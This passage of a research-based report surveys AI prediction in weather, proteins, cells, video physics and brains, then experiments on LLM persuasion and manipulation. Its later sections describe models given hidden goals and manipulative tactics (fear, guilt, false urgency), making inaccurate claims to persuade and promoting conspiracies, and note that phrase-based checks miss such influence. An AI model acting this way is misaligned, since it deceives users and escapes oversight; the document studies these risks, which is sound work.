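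The model still needs conventional forecasting because its starting point, called an analysis, comes partly from a physics-based model. This may change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) announced in *From observations to forecasts* (2026) that it was starting to run in real time an AI system that works directly from observations.

### How good the forecasts are

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an AI system alongside its conventional one, the usual standard for comparison. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the AI system's errors in forecasts several days ahead were typically 5–15% smaller than the conventional system's. For rain, the improvement was about 10%, equivalent to getting a forecast of the same quality half a day to a day earlier.

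WeatherNext 3 appears to be better still. In a six-week test in summer 2026, its errors for conditions above the surface were about 10% smaller than those of ECMWF's AI ensemble during the first week of the forecast. Rasp and colleagues estimate that it gains about six hours of lead time over its predecessor, released a little over a year earlier. Conventional forecasting has gained about a day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year.

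Some of the most impressive figures need careful interpretation. When the researchers checked WeatherNext 3's early rain forecasts against a satellite-based estimate of rainfall, the errors were up to 60% smaller than those of other leading systems, but the model had also been trained on that estimate. When they checked the forecasts against rain gauges, the errors were up to 10% smaller.

Not every comparison favours AI. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) found that ECMWF's uncorrected physics ensemble was substantially better than its AI ensemble at every range they studied. They also note that the AI system is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report that AI's lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain the models on recent data.

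Meteorologists often consider a forecast useful if the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather is at least 0.6. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) applied this test to forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 km up. Most AI models gave useful forecasts up to about 7 days ahead, and the best up to about 10. The threshold is fairly generous, since a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation.

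Forecasts for longer periods predict averages, such as whether a week will be warmer than usual. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that an AI system called MicroDuet won the autumn 2025 round of ECMWF's real-time contest for such forecasts. It placed first for every variable and range, ahead of corrected physics-based forecasts from six government agencies. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF introduced its own experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). But the atmosphere is chaotic, and an analysis cited in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that forecasts of large-scale patterns are no better than the long-run average after two to three weeks for single days and three to four weeks for longer averages.

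### Weather outside past experience

An AI model learns from past weather, so it might fail when a heatwave breaks all records, whereas the equations of physics apply at 41 degrees as much as at 31. An earlier study by Zhang and others found that AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much.

Each of those models produced a single forecast and was trained to keep its squared error small. Suppose hot air has an even chance of reaching London on Tuesday, and the temperature will be 40 degrees if it does and 30 if it doesn't. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 35, which misses the heatwave even if the model estimated its probability perfectly. An ensemble avoids this problem because about half its forecasts can be 40.

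*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics ensemble with the AI model WeatherNext 2, using forecasts up to five days ahead for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but WeatherNext 2 still had better Brier scores for records. Three days ahead, its score was 24% better than the uncorrected physics ensemble's, while the corrected ensemble's was 14% better.

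The results were less impressive at individual weather stations, where 50–52% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the AI ensembles. The AI ensembles still did better than the physics ensemble, for which the figure was 62–63%.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year, with forecasts up to ten days ahead. AI was better at forecasting record heat and cold at almost every range, including records broken by a large margin. For extreme wind, its advantage faded as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer.

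Forecasts are scored against reconstructions of past weather, which are themselves uncertain. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Many of the mismatched cases were close together in place and time, but changing the reconstruction can change which model scores best. Even years later, meteorologists don't have the exact state of the atmosphere that Laplace's intelligence would start from.

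ECMWF's AI system predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than its conventional system does, but underestimates their strength. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company's forecasts can give an extra day of warning. There is little evidence on how well AI predicts extreme rain, because such rain is rare enough that Rasp and colleagues left it for future work.

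*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), an ongoing comparison of models from weather services around the world, finds that AI's ten-day forecasts are highly accurate but unrealistically smooth. AI models also leave out some variables that forecasters need. One solution is a hybrid in which an AI forecast steers the large-scale pattern of a physics-based model, which fills in the local detail.

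### Proteins and cells

AI's best-known success in biology is predicting the shape of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts where each atom will be, using the protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. The similar sequences help partly because two positions in the chain that tend to change together across species are probably in contact in the folded protein. The model also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

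In 2020, AlphaFold 2 was tested in a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, on a scale where about 90 is comparable to laboratory methods. AlphaFold 2 is much less useful for proteins that have no fixed shape, and a biologist cannot tell from a correct shape alone what a drug will do to a living cell.

Predicting how cells respond to changes has been much harder. In a typical experiment, biologists switch off one gene in some cells and measure the activity of thousands of others. A model receives the gene activity in normal cells and the name of the switched-off gene, and predicts the activity in the altered cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models and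 found that none did better than deliberately simple methods.

High scores had hidden the problem. Suppose that biologists measure 5,000 genes and that switching one off changes the activity of 50. A model that predicts no change at all will be right about 99% of them. The useful test is whether it predicts the difference:

change = activity afterwards − activity in normal cells

*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) applied both tests to GEARS, a widely used neural network, for 509 genes whose effects were not in its training data.

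| Prediction | Correlation with the real change |
|---|---|
| GEARS | 0.076 |
| The average change from past experiments, for every gene | 0.267 |
| GEARS, retrained to predict changes | 0.179 |
| The same, also using the results of similar past experiments | 0.217 |
| Average of the past experiments whose results were really most similar | 0.592 |

GEARS's predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the total activity afterwards, yet it was worse at predicting the change than a method that ignores which gene the biologists switched off. The method in the last row can't be used in practice, because it needs the real result to pick the most similar experiments. But it shows that the existing data would support much better predictions if a model could identify which genes have similar effects. GEARS did much better, at 0.548, on another dataset, in which biologists had increased genes' activity.

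Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with three simple baselines on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs, and the complex models did not consistently outperform the baselines. In one test, all nine methods' predictions correlated above 0.9 with the real changes, but the methods identified only about a third of the 50 genes that changed most. In another, two methods predicted the direction of a drug's effects correctly about 81% of the time, but the predicted effects were less than 30% of their real size. A third method got the overall size roughly right but predicted the direction no better than chance.

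According to *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026), one common type of model predicts new responses accurately only when they resemble those in its training data. This would explain why simple averages do so well. It also means that predictions far from every known response deserve less trust. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that the complex models do better on some newer measures and considers the question open.

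Someone who wants to control a cell has the reverse problem. They know the state they want, such as healthy instead of cancerous, and need to find the change that would produce it. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to identify the causes of observed changes in unfamiliar cell types. GEARS and two other models designed to predict effects did little better than chance.

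### Everyday physics

A toddler knows that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. Developers hope that AI can learn such things from video. A video world model predicts what comes next from the frames so far and sometimes a proposed action.

Realistic video is weak evidence that a model has learned physics. In early 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues released Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from films of real events such as objects colliding or liquids spreading. A model receives the start of a video and generates the next five seconds. It scores 100 if its video matches the real one as closely as two recordings of the same event match each other. The best model scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones.

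Other tests compare models directly with people. Meta's IntPhys 2 has pairs of videos in which one is physically possible and the other is not, for example because an object vanishes behind a screen. People almost always identified the possible video, while most models in 2025 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. In MVPBench, another benchmark from that year, participants answer the same question about two nearly identical videos with different correct answers, and get credit only if both answers are right. People scored 92.9% and the best openly available model scored 40.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Video models have developed quickly since then, so current ones may be much closer to people.

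A model can be useful well before it reaches human accuracy if it can keep checking its predictions. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot data. To move an object, the model predicts what many possible actions would do, has the robot take the first step of the best plan, and checks the result before choosing the next step. It successfully picked things up and put them down 65–80% of the time, in rooms and with objects that were new to it.

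### The brain

To predict a person's choices from physics, as Laplace imagined, an AI would have to predict the activity of their brain. Researchers can test predictions of brain activity most completely in very small animals. A young zebrafish is transparent, so a microscope can record most of its brain at once. ZAPBench, which Google and its academic partners released in 2025, contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. Models receive a short part of the recording and predict roughly the next 30 seconds.

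The better models beat simple baselines, such as assuming that activity will stay the same, but left plenty of room for improvement. The recording has only about one frame per second, and a nerve impulse lasts around a thousandth of a second. So even a model with a perfect score would predict only a blurred version of the fish's brain activity for half a minute. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over a million times as many as the recording covers.

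In people, researchers usually predict how the brain responds to sights and sounds. Teams in the 2025 Algonauts contest trained models on dozens of hours of brain scans from each of four people watching television and films. Given new films, the models then predicted activity in 1,000 regions of each person's cortex, the brain's outer layer. On films unlike those in the training data, the winning model's predictions had an average correlation of about 0.21 with the scans. Scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would have scored well below 1.

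The models were given the film and predicted the brain's response to it. This is different from forecasting the brain, because they didn't need to predict what the person would think about next. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each region's signal also averaged the activity of around 16 million. For now, asking a person about a choice predicts it much better than scanning their brain.

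### What the successes have in common

Researchers had large amounts of suitable data for training both weather models and AlphaFold. The rules the models had to learn also stay the same, since air follows the same physics this year as last, and a given protein sequence usually folds in the same way. Researchers could also check the answers against measurements, so they could find errors and train the models to correct them.

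Cells meet these conditions less well. The dataset in Gao's test covers 60,400 cells but only 2,049 experimental conditions. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so there are roughly 200 million possible pairs to alter, and the same alteration can have different effects in different types of cell. Brain recordings are scarcer still, and brains change as they learn. Plentiful data is not enough on its own. There is far more video of everyday life than there are known protein structures, yet video models have made elementary mistakes, perhaps partly because video doesn't show how heavy or slippery objects are.

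The prediction tasks also differ. A weather model predicts what the atmosphere will do if nobody interferes with it, and decades of records contain millions of examples. A cell model has to predict the result of an intervention, often one that nobody has tried, and only new experiments can provide more examples.

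## Changing beliefs and actions through conversation

The only way to find out whether an AI can change someone's mind is to try it. LLMs have made these experiments much easier to run, because one program can hold thousands of conversations, and researchers can randomly vary the model, its instructions and what it knows about each participant.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of experiments, with nearly 77,000 adults in the UK, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues.

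1. A participant rates their agreement with several statements of a political opinion, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer decides at random whether they will have a persuasive conversation.
3. If so, an LLM tries to win them over, using one of eight strategies, also chosen at random. Participants earned their fixed fee after two turns and could stop there, but on average they carried on for seven turns and nine minutes.
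4. The participant rates the statements again.
5. The researchers compare the final ratings of people who had the conversation with those of people who did not.

The comparison group matters because ratings can change for reasons other than the conversation with the AI. Suppose the average rises from 45 to 57 among people who talked to the AI, and from 45 to 48 among people who did not, perhaps because answering the questions made them think. The treatment effect is then 12 minus 3, or 9 points. In several later experiments, the comparison group chats with an AI about something uncontroversial, such as recycling, so that both groups spend their time in similar ways.

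Gausen's team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses randomised trials to measure how persuasive a model's arguments are, although it would be cheaper to have an expert or another LLM judge them. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen explains that an argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already thought, so it can't be determined from a transcript alone.

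The conversations in the *Science* experiments moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's side, and moved those who had disagreed at the start an average of 15.2 points. Combining the best model, instructions and training would have raised these effects to an estimated 15.9 and 26.5 points.

These are points on a scale of agreement, so 9.4 does not mean that 9.4% of people switched sides. Everyone could have moved by 9.4 points, or a fifth of them could have moved by 47 points and the rest not at all. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) compares a shift of about ten points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, but still preferring white wine.

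Conversations with the AI were more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Two smaller American studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

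### What makes an AI more persuasive

Hackenburg's team estimated how much various changes to the AI would add to its effect.

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a model that predicts persuasion (openly available LLMs) | 2.3 |
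| The same (leading companies' LLMs) | 0.6 |
| Telling the LLM to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the LLM information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size but differed in their later training. That difference affected persuasiveness more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Bigger models are more persuasive if the later training is the same, but a company can gain more by changing that training than by building a much bigger model.

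The method in the fourth row of the table uses prediction directly to influence people. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far a participant's view would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading LLM wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So someone without access to a frontier model can still build a strong persuader. The method helped the leading companies' models less, possibly because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

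Simply training an LLM to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations hardly helped. It added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

The most effective of the eight strategies was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. LLMs told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and asks about the person's experiences.

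Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of checkable claims per conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all versions of the experiment, and 75% among models trained by the leading companies. The researchers did not vary density on its own, so other features of the denser conversations could explain some of this association.

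The extra claims were often wrong. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but for the March 2025 GPT-4o that share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of saying more, rather than a reason the arguments work. When the researchers told one LLM to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model producing as many facts as it can may run out of good ones and use weaker material.

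### How much it helps to know the person

Two studies found little benefit from tailoring persuasion to the individual, although a persuader with a psychological profile of every voter is a common fear about AI. Hackenburg's team tested three ways of using personal information. They added the participant's starting view and written reasons for it to the LLM's prompt. They trained LLMs on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other facts, such as age and party. They also gave all of it to the model that chose between replies. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Argyle and colleagues found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

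The main counterexample is Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic facts about its opponent, it succeeded 64.4% of the time, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such facts. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it does not isolate the effect of the information. The study was also small, with 900 participants. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites other experiments in which messages tailored to people's personality or values beat generic ones. The evidence is therefore mixed, but the largest experiments found small gains from tailoring.

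Personalisation can only help if different people respond to different arguments, and if the AI can tell who responds to which. Suppose there are two arguments for a new tram line, one about cost and one about clean air. Half the population moves by 12 points on hearing about cost and by 4 on hearing about clean air. The other half does the reverse. An AI that uses the same argument for everyone gets an average of 8 points, and one that always picks the right argument gets 12. If it picks correctly 60% of the time, it gets:

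0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8

A weak prediction of how a person will respond therefore adds less than a point. If everyone responds to the two arguments similarly, even a perfect prediction adds almost nothing.

The gains in the real experiments may have been small because LLMs are still poor at predicting what distinguishes one person from another, as the digital twins showed. They would therefore probably choose the wrong argument fairly often. Or people may respond more similarly than advertisers believe, in which case a more intelligent AI would gain little from profiling them. Either way, a model can already move people by several points with a well-supported case that it would make to almost anyone, so AI's present success at persuasion does not depend on predicting the individual.

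There are two reasons to think personal knowledge could still matter. First, the LLMs had only a rating, a short explanation and a few facts, much less than the two-hour interviews behind the best digital twins, let alone years of someone's private messages. Second, even an LLM with no background information receives information about the person during the conversation. If a participant says the tram line will ruin their street, the model can answer that objection. Every version of the experiment included this form of feedback, which works like a thermostat's.

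### AI against expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. However, results varied widely between the studies, many of which used short messages written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. None used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

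Newer models in live conversation do much better. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Each participant exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

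| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament among 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their own earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The most persuasive person among all the debaters and members of the public had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same experiments.

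The researchers then made the AI's replies shorter and slower. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to write about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12.

At human speed and length, then, the AI did as well as some of the best debaters in the world but no better. Its advantage came mostly from how much it could write, and there was no sign that it had a deeper insight into what moves people. That advantage is real, since a human debater can't type five times as much, but it probably has limits, because people can only read so fast. In these experiments, each doubling of the number of claims went with roughly the same increase in effect. Roughly tripling the number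 of claims, from 12 to 37, added 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, or one every seven seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation.

The format suited the AI in some ways. Everyone communicated by text, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. They also did not know the people they were trying to persuade. A friend or a doctor might do better, particularly face to face, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

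In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers' company had collected donations for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average donation by 17.2 pence, nearly three times the fundraisers' 6.4 pence.

But these are fractions of a pound, out of money that participants had only just received. In its ordinary work for the charity, the company raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, which is about £36 each. An argument that persuades someone to give an extra 17 pence may not persuade them to give £36 or sign up for a monthly payment. The experiment is good evidence that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, but weak evidence about larger sacrifices.

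### Getting people to act

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing someone's opinion also changes what they do. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, an LLM tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, for example to protect trees or end the suffering of mother pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button.

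Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used some newer models and strategies designed to produce action. These effects are large for a conversation of about seven minutes, and comparable to or larger than many measured effects of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not reliably produce the most signatures, which is surprising if changing people's minds is what makes them act. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight strategies in the second it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

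Facts and evidence about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions in the second experiment but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. Having people plan exactly when and how they would act did better, at 21.2, as did leading them through growing commitments, at 20.6. The most effective instructions, at 23.7, described all the techniques and let the model choose.

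The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. A modest relationship would be hard to detect with only 15 or eight versions and with strategies that all had fairly similar effects on signing. The result for information is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who already did. This separates two kinds of persuasion: converting people by changing what they want, and mobilising them to act on what they already want.

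Imagine that 500 of 1,000 people support a petition to protect trees. Without a conversation, 100 people sign, all of them supporters. If everyone talks to an AI first, 290 supporters sign, along with 10 people who had not supported the petition. Signatures triple, but 190 of the 200 new ones come from people who already agreed. An opinion survey might show only a small change, mostly among the 500 who did not support the petition at first.

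In an election, persuading an opposing voter to switch sides changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. Getting a supporter to vote who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by one, but may be far easier. A campaign can win a close election this way without changing anybody's mind.

Mobilising is limited by what people are already willing to do. An AI that is good at it could fill a square with protesters who share a grievance, which would be a serious form of power. But it could not use the same skill to make them march for something they oppose, as an all-powerful AI could. It would have to change their minds first, and so far the techniques that do this best are not the ones that mobilise best. The actions in these experiments were also easy. Signing a petition takes a minute, whereas quitting smoking or joining a strike can be hard even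 for someone who is convinced.

### Firmly held views

Many of the policy issues in these experiments are ones people rarely think about. Presidential candidates and conspiracy theories are a harder test, because people often have strong feelings about them and have heard many of the arguments.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports on conversations in which LLMs argued for leading candidates before elections in three countries. More than 2,300 Americans took part in late summer 2024. After talking to a chatbot that backed the opposing candidate, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Donald Trump, and Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged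 about ten points, according to Brewminate.

Even the American shifts were larger than the usual effects of political advertising, but they seldom changed how people planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, who found little benefit from tailoring messages in her own experiments, told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own candidate. Someone who rates Harris at 85 and Trump at 10 can move 4 points towards Trump and still be very likely to vote for Harris. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

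Conversation with an AI can weaken conspiracy beliefs, which many psychologists had assumed were more fixed. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, believers explained their theory and their evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to those points. Their belief fell by 20%, according to *I understand your perspective* (2026). That is a large change for one conversation, but someone who started at 80 out of 100 would typically still be at 64, on the believing side of the scale.

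Conversations with AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed average belief substantially, although arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, so debunking has an advantage if developers hold the AI to the truth.

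### How long the effects last

Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation, when the arguments are still fresh. A persuader who wants to change how someone votes or what they buy usually needs the effect to last longer.

In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. Roughly a third of the effect on voters also lasted more than a month.

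The longest follow-up was to the contest between AI and expert persuaders. In September 2026, the researchers invited the participants to answer the same questions again, about five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. When the people from the fundraising experiment received another £1, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

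Hackenburg and colleagues did not plan this follow-up when they designed the study, and people who return months later may differ from those who do not. The pattern is still plausible, because participants went back to their usual friends, newspapers and habits after a single conversation with the AI. An AI that people talk to every week could repeat its arguments and adjust them. The researchers do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether each conversation would have less effect than the one before.

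Fading matters less when persuasion only has to last a short time. A scammer needs a victim to believe a story only until the money is sent, and a campaign that reaches people on the morning of an election needs its effect to last only until they vote.

### People who do not change their minds

In the contest with expert persuaders, 48% of the people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. That is a large shift for a conversation of about 15 minutes, but roughly half did not end up supporting it, even though the AI had beaten world champions.

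In other experiments, a larger share of people were unaffected. In Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation raised agreement with an economic policy by 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion raised it by about 1 point. If the open conversation turned nobody against the policy, 79 out of every 100 people gave the same answer they would have given without it. By the same calculation, about 80 out of 100 people in the more successful petition experiment made the same decision about signing as they would have made otherwise.

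Some of these 80 people would have signed anyway, so the AI had no decision to change. Others refused after the conversation and would have refused without it. A few may have been close to signing, and a longer conversation or a better argument might have persuaded them.

Nobody can tell which individuals the AI did not influence. Someone whose rating goes from 40 to 45 may have found the AI slightly convincing, or may have answered differently the second time, as people do when they repeat a survey. Someone who stays at 40 might have moved towards 30 without the AI. An AI trying to steer someone cannot reliably measure its own effect either, and may be unable to distinguish agreement from a wish to end the chat.

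## Influence that people do not notice

In most of the persuasion experiments, people could see that someone was arguing for a position, so they could judge the argument and reject it. An AI can also influence people by hiding its aim, by making them want to keep using it, or by choosing what they see. These methods give people less to argue against, but their effects are often no larger than those of open argument.

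### Hidden aims in conversation

Suppose someone asks a shop's chatbot which mattress to buy, and the shop has secretly told it to push the most expensive one. The chatbot could praise that mattress and leave out its faults without saying anything false. The customer thinks the advice is for their benefit, so they are less suspicious of it than they would be of a sales pitch.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published experiments on hidden aims like this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

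1. A participant gives an initial view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In the investment version, for example, they split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one.
2. Some participants then talk to an AI that has a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talk to an AI that has the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. A control group reads one-sided information cards instead.
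3. The participant gives their view again and decides whether to act on it, for example by investing a small bonus from the study.

The table shows how many people changed sides, among those who started out against the position the AI or the cards favoured. It also shows how many of all the participants committed some of their bonus.

| | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
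| Changed sides: policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Changed sides: investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Changed sides: health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Committed money: policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Committed money: investment | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Committed money: health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy and investment, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did. On health, only the AI instructed to manipulate did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. The health cards looked like focus group reviews, which may have made them unusually convincing, and participants found the AI repetitive on this subject. The effects on spending were smaller, and only those on investment were statistically significant.

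How often the AI tried to manipulate people was a poor guide to how often it succeeded. The researchers used another LLM to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the AI given only a goal, yet the two versions changed similar numbers of minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those in which the AI maligned some group or cast doubt on people's usual sources were more likely to. These associations may not be causal, since an AI might, for example, appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. A developer who checks for manipulative phrases could therefore miss much of a model's influence.

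Results from one country may not apply in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or take another step, but the experiment strengthened their existing views less often. British and American participants were more alike. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they cannot show whether the AI had a larger effect in one country than in another.

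These experiments had no comparison group that talked to an AI without a hidden goal, so part of the effect may come from simply having a conversation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial, with 233 participants, that included such a group. Each participant faced three imaginary financial or emotional decisions with one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself for a conflict.

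People switched to a harmful option in just over 60% of the financial decisions when the AI had a hidden goal, compared with 28% or 36% when it tried to help them (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42% and 13%. Giving the AI established psychological tactics as well as a hidden goal did not increase harmful choices further in either kind of decision.

The tactics did make the AI's ulterior motives easier to notice. In the financial group, 29% of participants who faced the tactics mentioned signs of such motives without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose AI had only a hidden goal. Most people in both groups still called the AI helpful.

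These effects are large, but participants were making imaginary choices between options they had just encountered, with an AI as their adviser. DeepMind's largest effects also involved unfamiliar products, two investment funds the researchers made up. By contrast, the hidden persuasion in Kalla's experiment hardly changed people's political views. Hidden aims probably work best when people depend on the AI for information and can't easily check it. If so, the danger will grow as people hand more decisions to AI assistants, even if the assistants get no better at psychology.

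### Attachment and habit

An AI that people keep coming back to has more chances to influence them and to correct its mistakes. Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, can feel driven to keep playing a game that is no longer much fun.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI. The team, from AISI and the University of Oxford, trained a steering vector, a set of adjustments to the numbers inside a model as it writes. Adding the vector to Llama 3.1 70B made the model warmer, so that it joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers produced five versions of the model by varying how much of the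 vector they added or subtracted.

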